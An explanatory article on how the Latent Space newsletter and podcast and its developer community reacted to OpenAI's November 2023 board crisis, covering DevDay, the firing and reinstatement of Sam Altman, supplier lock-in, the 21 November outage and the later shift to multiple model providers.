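# Latent Space and the OpenAI Board Crisis of November 2023

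## The firing of Sam Altman and the engineers who depended on OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the following Tuesday the company agreed to take him back. In the days between, OpenAI had two interim chief executives, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly the whole staff threatened to quit.

Software developers outside OpenAI whose products ran on its models also had a practical stake in the crisis. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for these developers, published *The End of OpenAI Hegemony* (2023) on 18 November, the day after the firing. A year later, in the introduction to *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), Latent Space called the same events "the blip".

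### Latent Space and the AI engineer

Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx, and Alessio Fanelli host the podcast. On air in November 2023, Fanelli introduced himself as a partner and "CTO in Residence" at Decibel Partners, a venture capital firm, and swyx as the founder of Smol AI, a startup. So both worked or had money in the industry they covered. Readers and listeners also talked to one another on a Latent Space Discord server.

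The hosts call their audience "AI engineers", meaning people who write software around models that other companies have trained, rather than training their own. The software usually sends text to the model through an API, an interface that lets a program call another company's service for a charge per use. It might answer customers' questions or extract the dates and prices from a travel booking. Much of the work is deciding what text to send, checking what comes back and keeping the bill down. Many of these engineers used OpenAI in 2023. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted Altman's figure of two million developers a week for that year.

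When OpenAI made a major release, Latent Space usually gathered a few developers and recorded straight away. swyx called it one of the podcast's longest traditions to "convene emergency sessions and record the live thoughts of developers and founders", and saw the recordings more as oral history than as a source of perfect information. He said 22,000 people attended an earlier session about a ChatGPT feature that writes and runs code.

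### DevDay

On Monday 6 November, eleven days before the firing, OpenAI held its first developer conference, DevDay, in San Francisco. Latent Space estimated the audience at roughly 800,000 developers, about 8,000 of whom listened on a live stream it ran with another podcast, ThursdAI. The hosts recorded a recap the next day with Alex Volkov of ThursdAI and Simon Willison, an open-source developer. In *Weeknotes*, Willison (2023) recalled "a bewildering array of announcements". The episode, "AGI is Being Achieved Incrementally", came out almost immediately; Willison's link to it, in *137 items tagged “openai”*, is dated 8 November. A second hour consisted of interviews swyx had collected at the venue with Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia and several people from startups.

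The title comes from an argument in the show notes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Latent Space wrote that OpenAI's guiding principle was "slow takeoff", the idea that humanity does best if AGI arrives gradually, and that DevDay was an example of it in practice. On this reading, OpenAI had deliberately made its new products weaker than it could have. Latent Space's example was that they lacked a loop to keep an AI agent working indefinitely without human input, which many people considered a core part of an agent. This is a generous reading of a product launch, but it shows that Latent Space was already thinking about OpenAI's approach to safety before the board fired Altman.

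Most of the recap was about more immediate things. According to OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, could take in the equivalent of more than 300 pages of text at once. It cost $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens, compared with $0.03 and $0.06 for the standard GPT-4. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The price of a request with 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore fell from 24 cents to 9 cents. OpenAI also opened its image, vision and speech models to developers, and promised to pay the legal costs of customers who faced copyright claims over its generally available developer services.

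Cheaper and better models gave developers a reason to stay with OpenAI, and the Assistants API, which OpenAI launched the same day, made leaving harder. Until then, a developer's own program had kept the record of each conversation and sent the relevant part with every request. This was tedious (Volkov said he had repeatedly rewritten that code in different languages), but the developer could send the same text to a rival's model. Developers could now "hand off thread state management to OpenAI", as the company put it. They added each new message to a "thread" on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI kept track of the conversation.

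OpenAI offered to do the same with documents. A common way to have a model answer questions about a company's files is to cut the files into chunks, find the chunks closest to the question and give those to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. With the new service, developers uploaded the files and OpenAI did the cutting and searching. One developer, in *OpenAI DevDay Happened and I Have Opinions* (2023), built a question-and-answer tool in about an hour that would have taken days with a custom setup, but still worried about losing control, because developers could not see what the service was doing or tune the retrieval.

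Willison made the same complaint on the podcast, saying OpenAI had not explained how it chunked or searched the documents, "which means we can't use it as software engineers". Pricing was also unclear. Volkov had asked around the conference how OpenAI would charge for threads, and found that most of its staff didn't know. He eventually learned that developers still paid for the whole thread each time, not only the new message. Fanelli added that file storage cost about 20 cents per gigabyte per day for each assistant, which he calculated was some 300 times the price of ordinary cloud storage. His arithmetic is right, since a gigabyte came to $6 a month, against 2 cents for ordinary storage. Willison pointed out that the service was free until 17 November, which turned out to be the day of the firing.

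OpenAI also introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up in plain language, with a store to follow. Willison liked them because people who used his GPT would already be paying OpenAI $20 a month, whereas if he put a side project on the internet using his own API account, strangers could run up his bill. But this arrangement gives OpenAI the customer relationship as well as the model. swyx summed up OpenAI's message to companies as "Don't build your own websites", and build inside ChatGPT instead.

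The venture capital firm Work-Bench thought the announcements as a whole were "geared towards increasing lock-in to the OpenAI platform". In *The OpenAI Keynote*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that ChatGPT's success had turned OpenAI into a consumer company almost by accident. Consumers prefer one integrated product to a set of parts from different makers, so he doubted that OpenAI would ever really put developers first.

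I would not overstate the lock-in, though.

The Assistants API was in beta and eleven days old when the board fired Altman, so few businesses can have depended on it. swyx thought LangChain and LlamaIndex, the independent toolkits for similar work, were "not very threatened", because they offered far more customisation. Volkov had met several developers who meant to keep their own systems. Engineers had depended longer and more heavily on the GPT-4 models themselves, around which they had written and tested their prompts.

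swyx did talk about the risk of relying on OpenAI, but the risk he had in mind was its roadmap. A startup could spend months on a feature only for OpenAI to release its own version. DevDay came as some relief on that score, since OpenAI had now marked out its territory and left the rest open. Fanelli thought founders working on agents that run in the background should be pleased, because OpenAI had announced nothing of the kind.

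### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Four years later it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise the money. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2019), the company's primary duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles for developing AGI for everyone's benefit. All investors and employees signed agreements that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the paperwork opened with a warning in a big purple box. Returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

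The rules for directors followed the same logic. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Shareholders in an ordinary company can usually vote out a board they dislike. OpenAI's investors had no such vote. Microsoft, the largest of them, had put in billions of dollars, yet it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as the Fletcher School at Tufts University has noted. (The arrangement has since changed. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors have held conventional, uncapped shares since October 2025, though the nonprofit still appoints the for-profit's directors.)

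Three directors had left OpenAI's board in 2023 without being replaced, and by November six remained: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and chairman of the board; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws allowed a majority, four of the six, to remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

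### From the firing to the return

The board fired Altman at about noon Pacific time on 17 November. He had learned of the decision on a video call five to ten minutes earlier, and Microsoft also had little notice. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said that this hindered the board's ability to do its job and that the board no longer had confidence in him.

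The board gave no example of what Altman had said or withheld. It mentioned its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but did not accuse him of endangering that mission. It used the word "safety" only when describing the job of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom it named interim chief executive. Willison called the charge "a vague accusation" a few days later, which seems fair. Evidence about the board's reasons emerged only afterwards.

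The directors had expected Brockman to give up the chair and stay on as an employee. He quit the same afternoon (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*), and three senior researchers left too.

By Saturday 18 November the board was discussing Altman's return. It agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, then missed the deadline. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief, was by now pressing for Altman and Brockman to be reinstated, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The board replaced her that day with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence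 of wrongdoing by Altman.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team at the company, with Brockman and other departing OpenAI scientists. The same day OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. It had 505 signatures at first and eventually 745, out of a staff of about 770. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier, signed it and apologised publicly for his part.

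For an engineer with a product on OpenAI's API, that letter was arguably worse news than the firing. The service could continue under a new chief executive, but if everyone who signed had quit, about 25 people would have been left to run it. Some developers were already looking at other suppliers.

The two sides reached an agreement late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also returned, but neither regained a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman also accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Shear, whose tenure had lasted about two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

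## "The End of OpenAI Hegemony", the post of 18 November 2023

The post's subtitle is "How yesterday's events reshapes the AI Engineering landscape forever". The body is behind a paywall, so the public can't see why Latent Space expected a boardroom dispute to permanently change its readers' work.

The only other part that anyone can read for free is a note added after Altman's return. In it, Latent Space called the post a "quick take on a live situation that is now resolved" and wrote that, with OpenAI "so back", "most of the analysis in this post is now invalid". It left the post up "for historical interest". The correction is blunt and, to Latent Space's credit, sits right under the title. But readers without a subscription can't see the analysis it corrects. "Most" implies that some of the analysis held up, but Latent Space doesn't specify which part in the note.

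Whatever the post argued, it had little evidence to draw on yet. OpenAI had lost Altman, Brockman and three senior researchers. The staff letter and Microsoft's announcement, which made a collapse look likely, came two days later.

### The live session on the day of the firing

Latent Space had already reacted once, on 17 November. In the show notes for *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel released that day, it mentioned that "17k people joined our emergency pod on Sam Altman's ouster today", but did not name the pod's platform or speakers.

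The session apparently never became a podcast episode. Latent Space's *Sitemap* for 2023 lists only the paywalled post about the firing, and no recording about it. The next audio episode, released on 29 November, was about data science notebooks.

Alessio and swyx's earlier "Emergency Pods" had covered products that listeners could start using. They released the first on 24 March 2023, about ChatGPT's "App Store Moment", with Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI as a guest. They did another when OpenAI cut a price by 75% and gave developers a way to connect its models to their own functions. The session on the firing departed from that habit, but it drew about twice as many people as had listened live to the DevDay broadcast.

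Other podcasts left a much fuller record. Hard Fork, the *New York Times* technology podcast, recorded an emergency episode within hours of the firing. On Monday 20 November, Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, and two colleagues spent over an hour trying to work out what had happened on Decoder's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023). ChinaTalk, a podcast mainly about China and technology, discussed AI safety and how US–China regulation might have come up with the board. Its notes on Podbean credit the host's mother with a picture of Altman being fired, which she made with OpenAI's image generator for the family group chat.

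The Cognitive Revolution was the most informative about the board itself. Its host, Nathan Labenz, had been on the "red team" that looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release, and had seen how the board handled safety concerns. He recorded the special episode, *Sam Altman Fired from OpenAI* (2023), at noon Pacific time on 21 November, hours before the two sides agreed on Altman's return, and released it the next day. Like Latent Space's post, it was partly overtaken by the news. The deal removed most of the value of the post's forecast of OpenAI's decline, but Labenz's first-hand experience of the board was still worth hearing.

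### Nathan Lambert's case that OpenAI would fall back

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had appeared on Latent Space's Llama 2 episode that year, wrote an essay while Altman's return was still under negotiation. The essay, which is free to read, shows how a well-informed person could think OpenAI's dominance was in danger. It gives only Lambert's view and does not indicate what the paywalled post contains.

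In Interconnects' *OpenAI’s shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us*, Lambert was concerned with influence as much as market share. Altman had become the public face of AI and had spoken to Congress and foreign governments. Lambert wrote that this gave OpenAI "astounding" control over what politicians, researchers and developers thought was possible. OpenAI had used that position to argue that safety justified keeping its research closed, and its ability to make that argument was at risk if Altman's job was.

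Lambert wanted more openness. His existing argument against the closed approach, which he called the "trust me bro" argument, was that even a well-run company that cares about safety will probably miss things if it works alone, so outsiders should be able to check its work. He thought the firing would muddle this argument, because people would now distrust OpenAI over boardroom politics, when the better reason was that any group has blind spots. He also expected advocates of openness to present it as a cure for corporate incompetence, and warned that open projects can be run incompetently too.

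Lambert expected staff departures to have a "meaningful impact" on OpenAI's ability to train models. The median employee had joined only in April 2023, seven months earlier. He also thought outsiders overrated how well OpenAI understood its own methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. According to Lambert, OpenAI got past problems with this method by adding computing power to a recipe that worked, without understanding it from first principles. If he was right, OpenAI could lose much of its skill if experienced employees left.

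Lambert concluded from this that, at least in the short term, "there is no timeline where it just pulls them ahead further". He expected the pressure to race to ease, but he did not expect the rest of the industry to slow down, because too much money had been invested and too many products already used the models. He was impatient with Anthropic, a rival lab that, by his account, justified its part in the race by saying it would never pass OpenAI. If OpenAI did slow down, he thought, Anthropic could stop worrying about such games.

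Cohere, a smaller model supplier, had a "lifeline" simply by being stable. Apple had more time to plan. Google might have an insurmountable lead in resources "if they figure out how to ship anything".

The essay is more convincing on OpenAI's weaknesses than on openness as the remedy. Lambert pointed out that customers can easily remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own data), which he considered a liability problem for companies that sell access through an API. A reader replied that this should make people more worried about open models, because anyone could use a powerful system for any purpose. The reader has a point, because a company that runs the model itself can watch for abuse and cut a customer off, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This objection doesn't undermine Lambert's case for outside audits,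 but he needs a further argument for releasing the models.

### How the forecast failed in four days

For a day or two, events went as the pessimists expected. On 20 November Dylan Patel, Latent Space's guest the previous Friday, and his colleague Nishball wrote that "OpenAI has imploded" and that Microsoft had "ended up with the core OpenAI research team" (Patel and Nishball, 2023, *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*). In their headline, they called what was left a "rump state". Like Latent Space's post, this was a quick take for paying subscribers, and it went out of date even faster.

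They mistakenly treated an announcement as a completed move. In their letter, OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft only if the board stayed. The letter looked like the start of OpenAI's collapse, but it also put strong pressure on the board to prevent one. Once most of the directors who had removed Altman agreed to go and he was on his way back, the employees had little reason to leave, so the deal removed the largest danger to OpenAI's models.

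Observers disagreed about how strong Microsoft's position was. Fortune (2023) called it "clearly the power player here", with massive leverage over OpenAI, while Lambert called it "extremely exposed". Both descriptions fit, because Microsoft could not control the board that its investment depended on but was rich enough to hire OpenAI's whole staff. If it had, Microsoft's hegemony might have replaced OpenAI's, which would not have given engineers much more independence.

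Even after Altman returned, customers knew that four people could remove the chief executive of their main supplier without warning, whoever held the job. That gave them a reason to have a second supplier ready, but it fell far short of ending OpenAI's hegemony.

### Whether OpenAI lost its lead later

OpenAI's hegemony did end, about two years after the post. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI had been first with ChatGPT and so "looked unstoppable" until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it. The Information also wrote that OpenAI had lost its once sizable lead, and attributed this mainly to Gemini 3.

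Google's lead was no more secure, since according to Axios the industry's leader now changes every few months. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026) that OpenAI had neither a clear competitive lead nor a unique technology.

The board crisis might have caused this after a delay. The pseudonymous writer Gwern took the idea seriously in 2024, when Sutskever left for good, and asked in *Is OpenAI OK?* whether very fast growth and the fight over Altman had cost OpenAI its "mojo". This resembles Lambert's worry about departing staff. But Gwern had first begun to wonder in 2021, when a group of researchers left to start Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. They had left more than two years before the firing. The crisis may have added to OpenAI's losses, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because OpenAI stayed ahead for most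 of the following two years.

Latent Space's interview with Dylan Patel, published on the day of the firing, offered a better explanation. Patel argued that larger models would keep getting better and that Google would have "more compute than any other company in the world", by a wide margin. Google kept the number of its own AI chips secret, so his firm estimated it from the supply chain, using what Google had ordered and who was assembling and testing the machines. Altman had mocked an earlier chart of these estimates as Google's recruitment marketing. Neither Patel's argument nor Lambert's remark about Google's resources involves OpenAI's board. Both fit what happened in 2025 quite well, although such a quick turnover of leaders suggests that having the most chips does not alone determine who leads.

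For AI engineers the change was more gradual than the rankings suggest. In a post written after the release of Gemini 2, Latent Space described a typical case. A developer first builds on OpenAI's API and gets a million users. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet proves very good at coding, DeepSeek offers cheap reasoning, and Amazon and Google compete on price. The developer wants all of them, but their APIs "don't quite match", so someone has to write a layer of code that hides the differences. The developer in this account adds suppliers for quality and cost, not for fear of another boardroom crisis.

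A survey of 656 app builders by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, found a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI continues to dominate AI landscape among developers*, 87% used OpenAI's models, but respondents used two providers on average, and 60% had changed vendors in the previous six months. Nearly a third used DeepSeek. OpenAI's hegemony had therefore ended only in the sense that engineers had alternatives, since most still used its models.

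By 2026 swyx was describing a contest among several strong companies. On a joint episode with the podcast Unsupervised Learning, swyx and its host, Jacob Effron, discussed the "coding wars" between companies whose AI writes software. MarketNews' *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026) gives annualised revenue of about $2.5 billion for Anthropic's Claude Code and roughly $2 billion each for OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor.

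They also discussed a "playbook" for what swyx calls agent labs. These companies start with the best models they can buy, specialise in one field and later train their own models. For engineers who were stuck with OpenAI in 2023, this is a way to stop depending on any lab, but only if they can afford the training.

swyx did see one way that customers could become harder to win over. The episode's notes, as MarketNews reproduces them, predict that personalised memory will increasingly shape which products people choose. An engineer can switch models in an afternoon if the new one is better at the same task. It would take longer to replace one that has spent a year learning how its user works.

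## How builders in the Latent Space community reacted

AI News, a newsletter that swyx was testing at the time, is the main record of how Latent Space's readers and listeners reacted to the crisis. The newsletter used a language model to summarise each day's messages on about ten chat servers for people who work on AI, including the Latent Space Discord.

AI News' summaries are useful but clumsy. *AI Discords Newsletter 11/22/2023* (2023) reports that the Discord's paper club would hear a talk featuring Elon Musk, which is almost certainly a mistake. *AI Discords Newsletter 11/21/2023* (2023) first went out without a Latent Space section, and the full version, sent the next day, credits OpenAI with Mistral, a model from a French company of the same name. In *AI Discords Newsletter 11/27/2023* (2023), one channel's summary is just a generated apology for being unable to write one. A year later,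 in *Gemini (Experimental-1114) retakes #1 LLM rank with 1344 Elo* (2024), AI News called itself "recursively summarized". If the model summarises its own summaries, mistakes can carry over from one stage to the next.

The machine-written summaries are probably right about the gist of the suggestions they attribute to particular members, but it is harder to judge from a paraphrase how worried people were.

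The record is also limited. AI News published no issue between 16 and 20 November, so it missed the firing, the weekend's negotiations and members' first reactions to "The End of OpenAI Hegemony". The 20 November issue names eight people in the server's general channel, too few to represent the roughly 17,000 who had joined Latent Space's live session three days earlier.

### The Latent Space Discord from 20 to 27 November

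On Monday 20 November, AI News' *AI Discords Newsletter 11/20/2023* (2023) counted 13 messages in the general channel, one fewer than in *AI Discords Newsletter 11/16/2023* (2023), the last issue before the firing. Members had just heard that Altman and Brockman were going to Microsoft. One predicted that Microsoft might have nothing more to do with OpenAI in two or three years. Another joked about a "Clippy AGI", after the animated paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.

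A third member said that 505 of OpenAI's 700 employees would move to Microsoft. Those 505 were the first to sign the staff letter, in which they only threatened to move, so either the member or the summarising model had misreported the threat as a decision.

Then someone asked whether OpenAI's customers should switch supplier, and two others suggested using GPT through Azure, the cloud service where Microsoft ran OpenAI's models and sold access to them. This was the least disruptive move for an engineer, because the model stayed the same and existing prompts should still work. Satya Nadella had also promised that Microsoft would go on supporting GPT-4. Azure was a better solution for the short term than the long term, though. If OpenAI fell apart, Microsoft could keep GPT-4 running, but somebody would still have to build its successor.

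Not everyone was thinking about leaving. The same issue mentions a member who had built a custom GPT to explain acronyms and formulas in the paper club's reading. OpenAI had announced custom GPTs two weeks earlier.

On 21 November the channel was twice as busy, with 26 messages. AI News reported that one member was worried about relying on the OpenAI API after the recent drama and wanted a good, convenient alternative. This member was considering Anthropic's Claude, or Replicate and Hugging Face, which charge to run open models (models that anyone can download). Another member suggested Google, and recommended Anyscale, a third host of open models, for its speed and low cost.

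An engineer who switched to Claude or Google's models would have depended on another company with its own board and plans. With an open model such as Meta's Llama 2, an engineer who had a dispute with one host could have moved the same model to another, but in 2023 no open model was yet as good as GPT-4.

Anthropic happened to release a new model, Claude 2.1, the same day. It could handle 200,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic said it made things up half as often as the previous version. It could also now use a developer's own tools. A Latent Space member posted the news in the general channel. On another server, LLM Perf Enthusiasts, someone was disappointed that Claude 2.1 wasn't available in Canada.

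Altman was back by the 22 November issue. One member mentioned his return and suggested that distrust might persist in the market anyway. The summary includes no reply to this remark. The channel had 12 messages, and other members were asking about ChatGPT's context window or what "test-time search" meant.

AI News then skipped four days. When it returned on 27 November, none of the six messages in the general channel was about the crisis. Someone was organising drinks in Singapore. Another member had compared versions of GPT-4 and found that the best one depended on the use. Members were still using OpenAI's models, even if they trusted the company less. Three days later, AI News' *AI Discords Newsletter 11/30/2023* (2023) recorded swyx sharing news that investors in Stability AI wanted its chief executive to resign.

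### The outage of 21 November

Engineers also had a more ordinary reason to look for alternatives that week. On 21 November, a large share of requests to OpenAI failed for about three and a half hours. At the worst point, three quarters of requests to ChatGPT failed.

OpenAI blamed database maintenance. The database supported a service that checks who is making each request across all of OpenAI's products. Two copies of the database, called read replicas, handled lookups, and the maintenance made both fail at once. Staff tried several times to revive them or start replacements in other regions. Eventually, OpenAI and its service provider got two new copies running in the original region.

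On the Latent Space Discord, a member who was getting errors asked whether Microsoft could be behind them. Another pointed to OpenAI's status page, which already mentioned the database. Windows Central made a similar connection to the week's events in its headline, "ChatGPT is down worldwide with widespread service outages as the OpenAI ship burns without Sam Altman".

OpenAI's account gives no sign that the firing caused the outage. ChatGPT and the API had also gone down earlier in November, while Altman was still in charge. OpenAI attributed those earlier problems to an attack that flooded its servers with traffic, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023).

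Still, the crisis made the outage more worrying. Customers normally assume that a company's staff will fix a database failure, but that week nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit. One member of LLM Perf Enthusiasts who couldn't get into ChatGPT was unsure, given recent events, how such problems would be handled in future. OpenAI restored the service the same day.

The outage seems to have changed what people did more than the boardroom dispute. The Latent Space member who had pointed to the status page tried some models on Anyscale while OpenAI was down, and found them quite usable. The summaries mention nobody else on the server trying a new supplier that week. On the Discord of Nous Research, a group that trains and releases open models, a member decided to sign up for Azure, again because of the outage. (AI News summarised the Latent Space conversation about the outage in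 two successive issues, which makes it look like a longer discussion than it was.)

### How a fallback works

On 21 November, a developer on the Discord for LangChain, the independent toolkit, offered a more permanent remedy, an "emergency" tool that moves requests between OpenAI and Azure. Such code is called a fallback because it switches to a second supplier when the first fails.

Suppose a hotel's website uses GPT-3.5 to answer guests' questions. A guest asks about parking, but OpenAI is down, so the program gets an error. It tries again, waiting longer after each failure to avoid overloading the server. After five failures in a row, it stops using OpenAI for at least ten minutes and sends the question to Azure. Azure has the same model under a different name, "gpt-35-turbo" instead of "gpt-3.5-turbo", so the program looks up the right name in a list the developer wrote, and the guest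 gets an answer a little late.

Developers can change the settings of five failures and ten minutes given in the tool's documentation, PyPI's *OpenAI Load Balancer*. When load balancing is on, the tool splits requests between the two suppliers even if both are working, so a developer who wants to use Azure only as a backup has to turn load balancing off.

To use the tool, a developer only had to list the two suppliers and replace one name in each existing request, but getting access to Azure could take longer. The tool's maker offered to introduce funded startups to an account executive who could speed up access. A Nous Research member said applicants needed an email address at their own domain. The same member found Azure 40 to 50% faster than OpenAI's own API, and another thought it was more stable.

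Luo built the tool because "we were running into production issues with OpenAI", according to *Open Source OpenAI+Azure Fail Safe*, and not because of the board. It would have given only limited protection against OpenAI's collapse, since both OpenAI and Azure were running OpenAI's models. A fallback to Claude would have covered that risk too, but it would have taken more work. A prompt tuned for one model often gives worse results on another, so the engineer would need to write and test a second set of prompts.

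### Open models and safety on other servers

Members of the AI Engineer Foundation, a group interested in common technical standards, worried more about power being concentrated in one company. On 20 November, one member said they expected most of OpenAI's staff to follow Altman to Microsoft, which might end OpenAI. The member wanted developers to turn to open models because "we don't want one company holding all the cards".

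Another member suggested a more modest idea, a standard way for developers to specify the form of a model's output, which might include ordinary text, code to run, or a request to use one of the developer's functions. If every supplier accepted the same specification, developers could change suppliers without rewriting the code that handles replies, although the models would still differ in quality.

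The next day a third member doubted that open models could catch up. Companies such as Microsoft add other software around a model, including safeguards, and this member thought businesses would always go to large providers for the best performance. The most anyone could hope for, in the member's view, was a few more large providers. This is a fair objection to relying entirely on open models, but a company might still want one as a backup.

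Nous Research's server was far busier, with 721 messages in its general channel in the issue of 20 November, about 55 times as many as in Latent Space's. The server's size explains part of that gap, but the crisis clearly increased activity too. The server's off-topic channel went from 59 messages in the issue of 16 November to 332 on the 20th, then fell to 12 by the 22nd. Latent Space's general channel had little activity on the Monday. Perhaps its members had said what they wanted over the weekend, or were talking somewhere else.

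Discussion increased, but the quality of the information did not improve. One Nous Research member said 40% of OpenAI's staff had already left, and another joked that the board had fired Altman because OpenAI had achieved AGI.

In the off-topic channel, accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, argued with members who put safety first. One member linked to an article about a chatbot, based on the open model GPT-J, that had reportedly persuaded someone to take their own life. AI News calls the opinions "passionate" but gives almost none of the arguments. The next day a member worried that if companies make every chatbot helpful and harmless, people may learn to trust chatbots unconditionally, and a later AI agent could exploit that trust.

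The Latent Space summaries contain no debate of this kind, perhaps because the two groups did different work. Nous Research trained and released models, so the question of how fast to go was partly about its own conduct. Latent Space's engineers mostly bought access to other people's models and needed to know whether the service would continue. But 13 messages are too few to conclude that they didn't care about safety.

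### Whether builders switched

More than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend after the firing, according to an unnamed source in *OpenAI’s Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google*, by Holmes, Gardizy and colleagues. Fortune (2023) added that others had approached Cohere or were considering Llama 2. A hundred is a small number compared with the two million weekly developers Altman claimed, although those who contacted a rival may well have been large customers.

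Arjun Bansal, whose company Log10 makes tools for developers, also got more calls from customers who wanted to use OpenAI less. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Shakeup Has Companies Seeking Alternatives*, he says they asked how to try other providers "with minimal disruption to how their code is set up". Bansal had something to sell these customers, but people on the Latent Space Discord were asking much the same question.

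After his return, however, Altman told staff in a message published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that OpenAI "did not lose a single customer". This could well be true of large companies with contracts. It is harder to believe of everyone who paid for the API by use, since they could leave without telling anybody. A company that sent half its requests to Claude would also still have counted as a customer.

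Later reporting found the same sort of partial move. According to *OpenAI turmoil pushes customers to diversify*, companies weren't dropping their deals outright but might give some of their future work to competitors. One executive, whose company already used several suppliers' models, still used ChatGPT but was glad not to be tied to it.

In a Vercel survey that TechRadar covered in 2025, 83% of app builders still relied on OpenAI's API.

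The move towards using several suppliers began before the crisis. In *This AI newsletter is all you need #75*, Louie Peters, a co-founder of the publisher Towards AI, wrote that he expected the events to support a "pre-existing trend" towards products whose model the developer could replace at short notice, and gave the instability of OpenAI's governance as a reason. Before the board fired Altman, swyx had been using the Latent Space Discord to explore model routing, in which a program chooses between models for each request.

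## The monthly recaps, the board's motives and the place of safety

After Altman returned, Latent Space joked about the crisis in the subtitle of *We Are Running Out of Low-Background Tokens (Nov 2023 Recap)*, promising "100% less OpenAI drama" and "100% more Laundry Buddy". Laundry Buddy was a custom GPT from OpenAI that gave advice on stains and washing-machine settings. The recap's lead story was about AI-written text getting into the data that companies use to train new models, though the recap may still have covered the crisis elsewhere.

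The title comes from a comparison by Jeff Huber of the database company Chroma. As Fanelli later explained, atomic bomb tests left radiation in much of the steel made afterwards, so older, "low-background" steel became precious. Text from before chatbots is similar because people almost certainly wrote it, while nobody can be sure that a person wrote anything newer. Fanelli expected engineers to spend more time cleaning data, and even to search it for sentences in which a chatbot mentions that OpenAI made it.

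### The Four Wars of the AI stack

swyx had been writing these recaps since about August 2023. In the next one, Latent Space's *The Four Wars of the AI Stack (Dec 2023 Recap)*, he sorted much of the industry's news into four contests. The hosts talked them through on Latent Space's *The Four Wars of the AI Stack*, an audio episode that Latent Space released on 25 January 2024.

The wars were over data, computing power, multimodality (models that handle images, sound or video as well as text), and "RAG/Ops", meaning the tools for retrieving documents and running AI products.

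In the data war, writers, artists and publishers wanted credit or payment for work that AI companies had trained on. The *New York Times* had just sued OpenAI, and swyx expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. In the multimodality war, OpenAI and Google were building models to do everything, while startups such as Midjourney (images) and ElevenLabs (voices) each did one thing well. swyx thought the market was so big that everyone would win, so "war" is not quite the right word. He also admitted that the databases, frameworks and monitoring tools in the fourth war mostly work together, although their makers had begun to copy one another's products.

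The war over computing power mattered most to anyone who had thought of leaving OpenAI in November. Several companies were competing to host Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and Fanelli recalled the price falling by about 90% in a week. swyx calculated that a host had to charge about 51 cents per million tokens to break even if its chips were busy half the time, and he thought the true figure was nearer 75 cents. Anyscale, which a Latent Space member had tried during the November outage, charged 50 cents, and DeepInfra charged 27. If swyx was right, some of the most attractive alternatives to OpenAI were selling at a loss, and their customers couldn't count on the prices lasting.

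swyx's own highlight of December was Google's release of Gemini. He thought the marketing was dishonest, but he was glad of a credible alternative, because otherwise "we live in a open AI only world". This was two months after Latent Space had announced the end of OpenAI's hegemony.

### What swyx left out

swyx said he chose the wars by asking where the money, power, people and impact were. Safety is not among the four. It is not among the subjects he mentioned considering and leaving out either, which included AI agents, open-source AI and models that write code. The hosts don't discuss AI safety anywhere in the episode. The nearest they come is privacy: swyx had invested in Tab, a wearable device that listens all day, and suspected that its maker disliked him for asking for an off button.

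Safety could easily have qualified by swyx's test. The board crisis had just involved a great deal of money and a struggle for power, and the possible impact of unsafe AI is about as large as any. Safety was most likely left out because of the word "stack", which engineers use for the layers of technology under a product. All four wars affected what an engineer could buy and at what price. swyx didn't give this reason himself, though.

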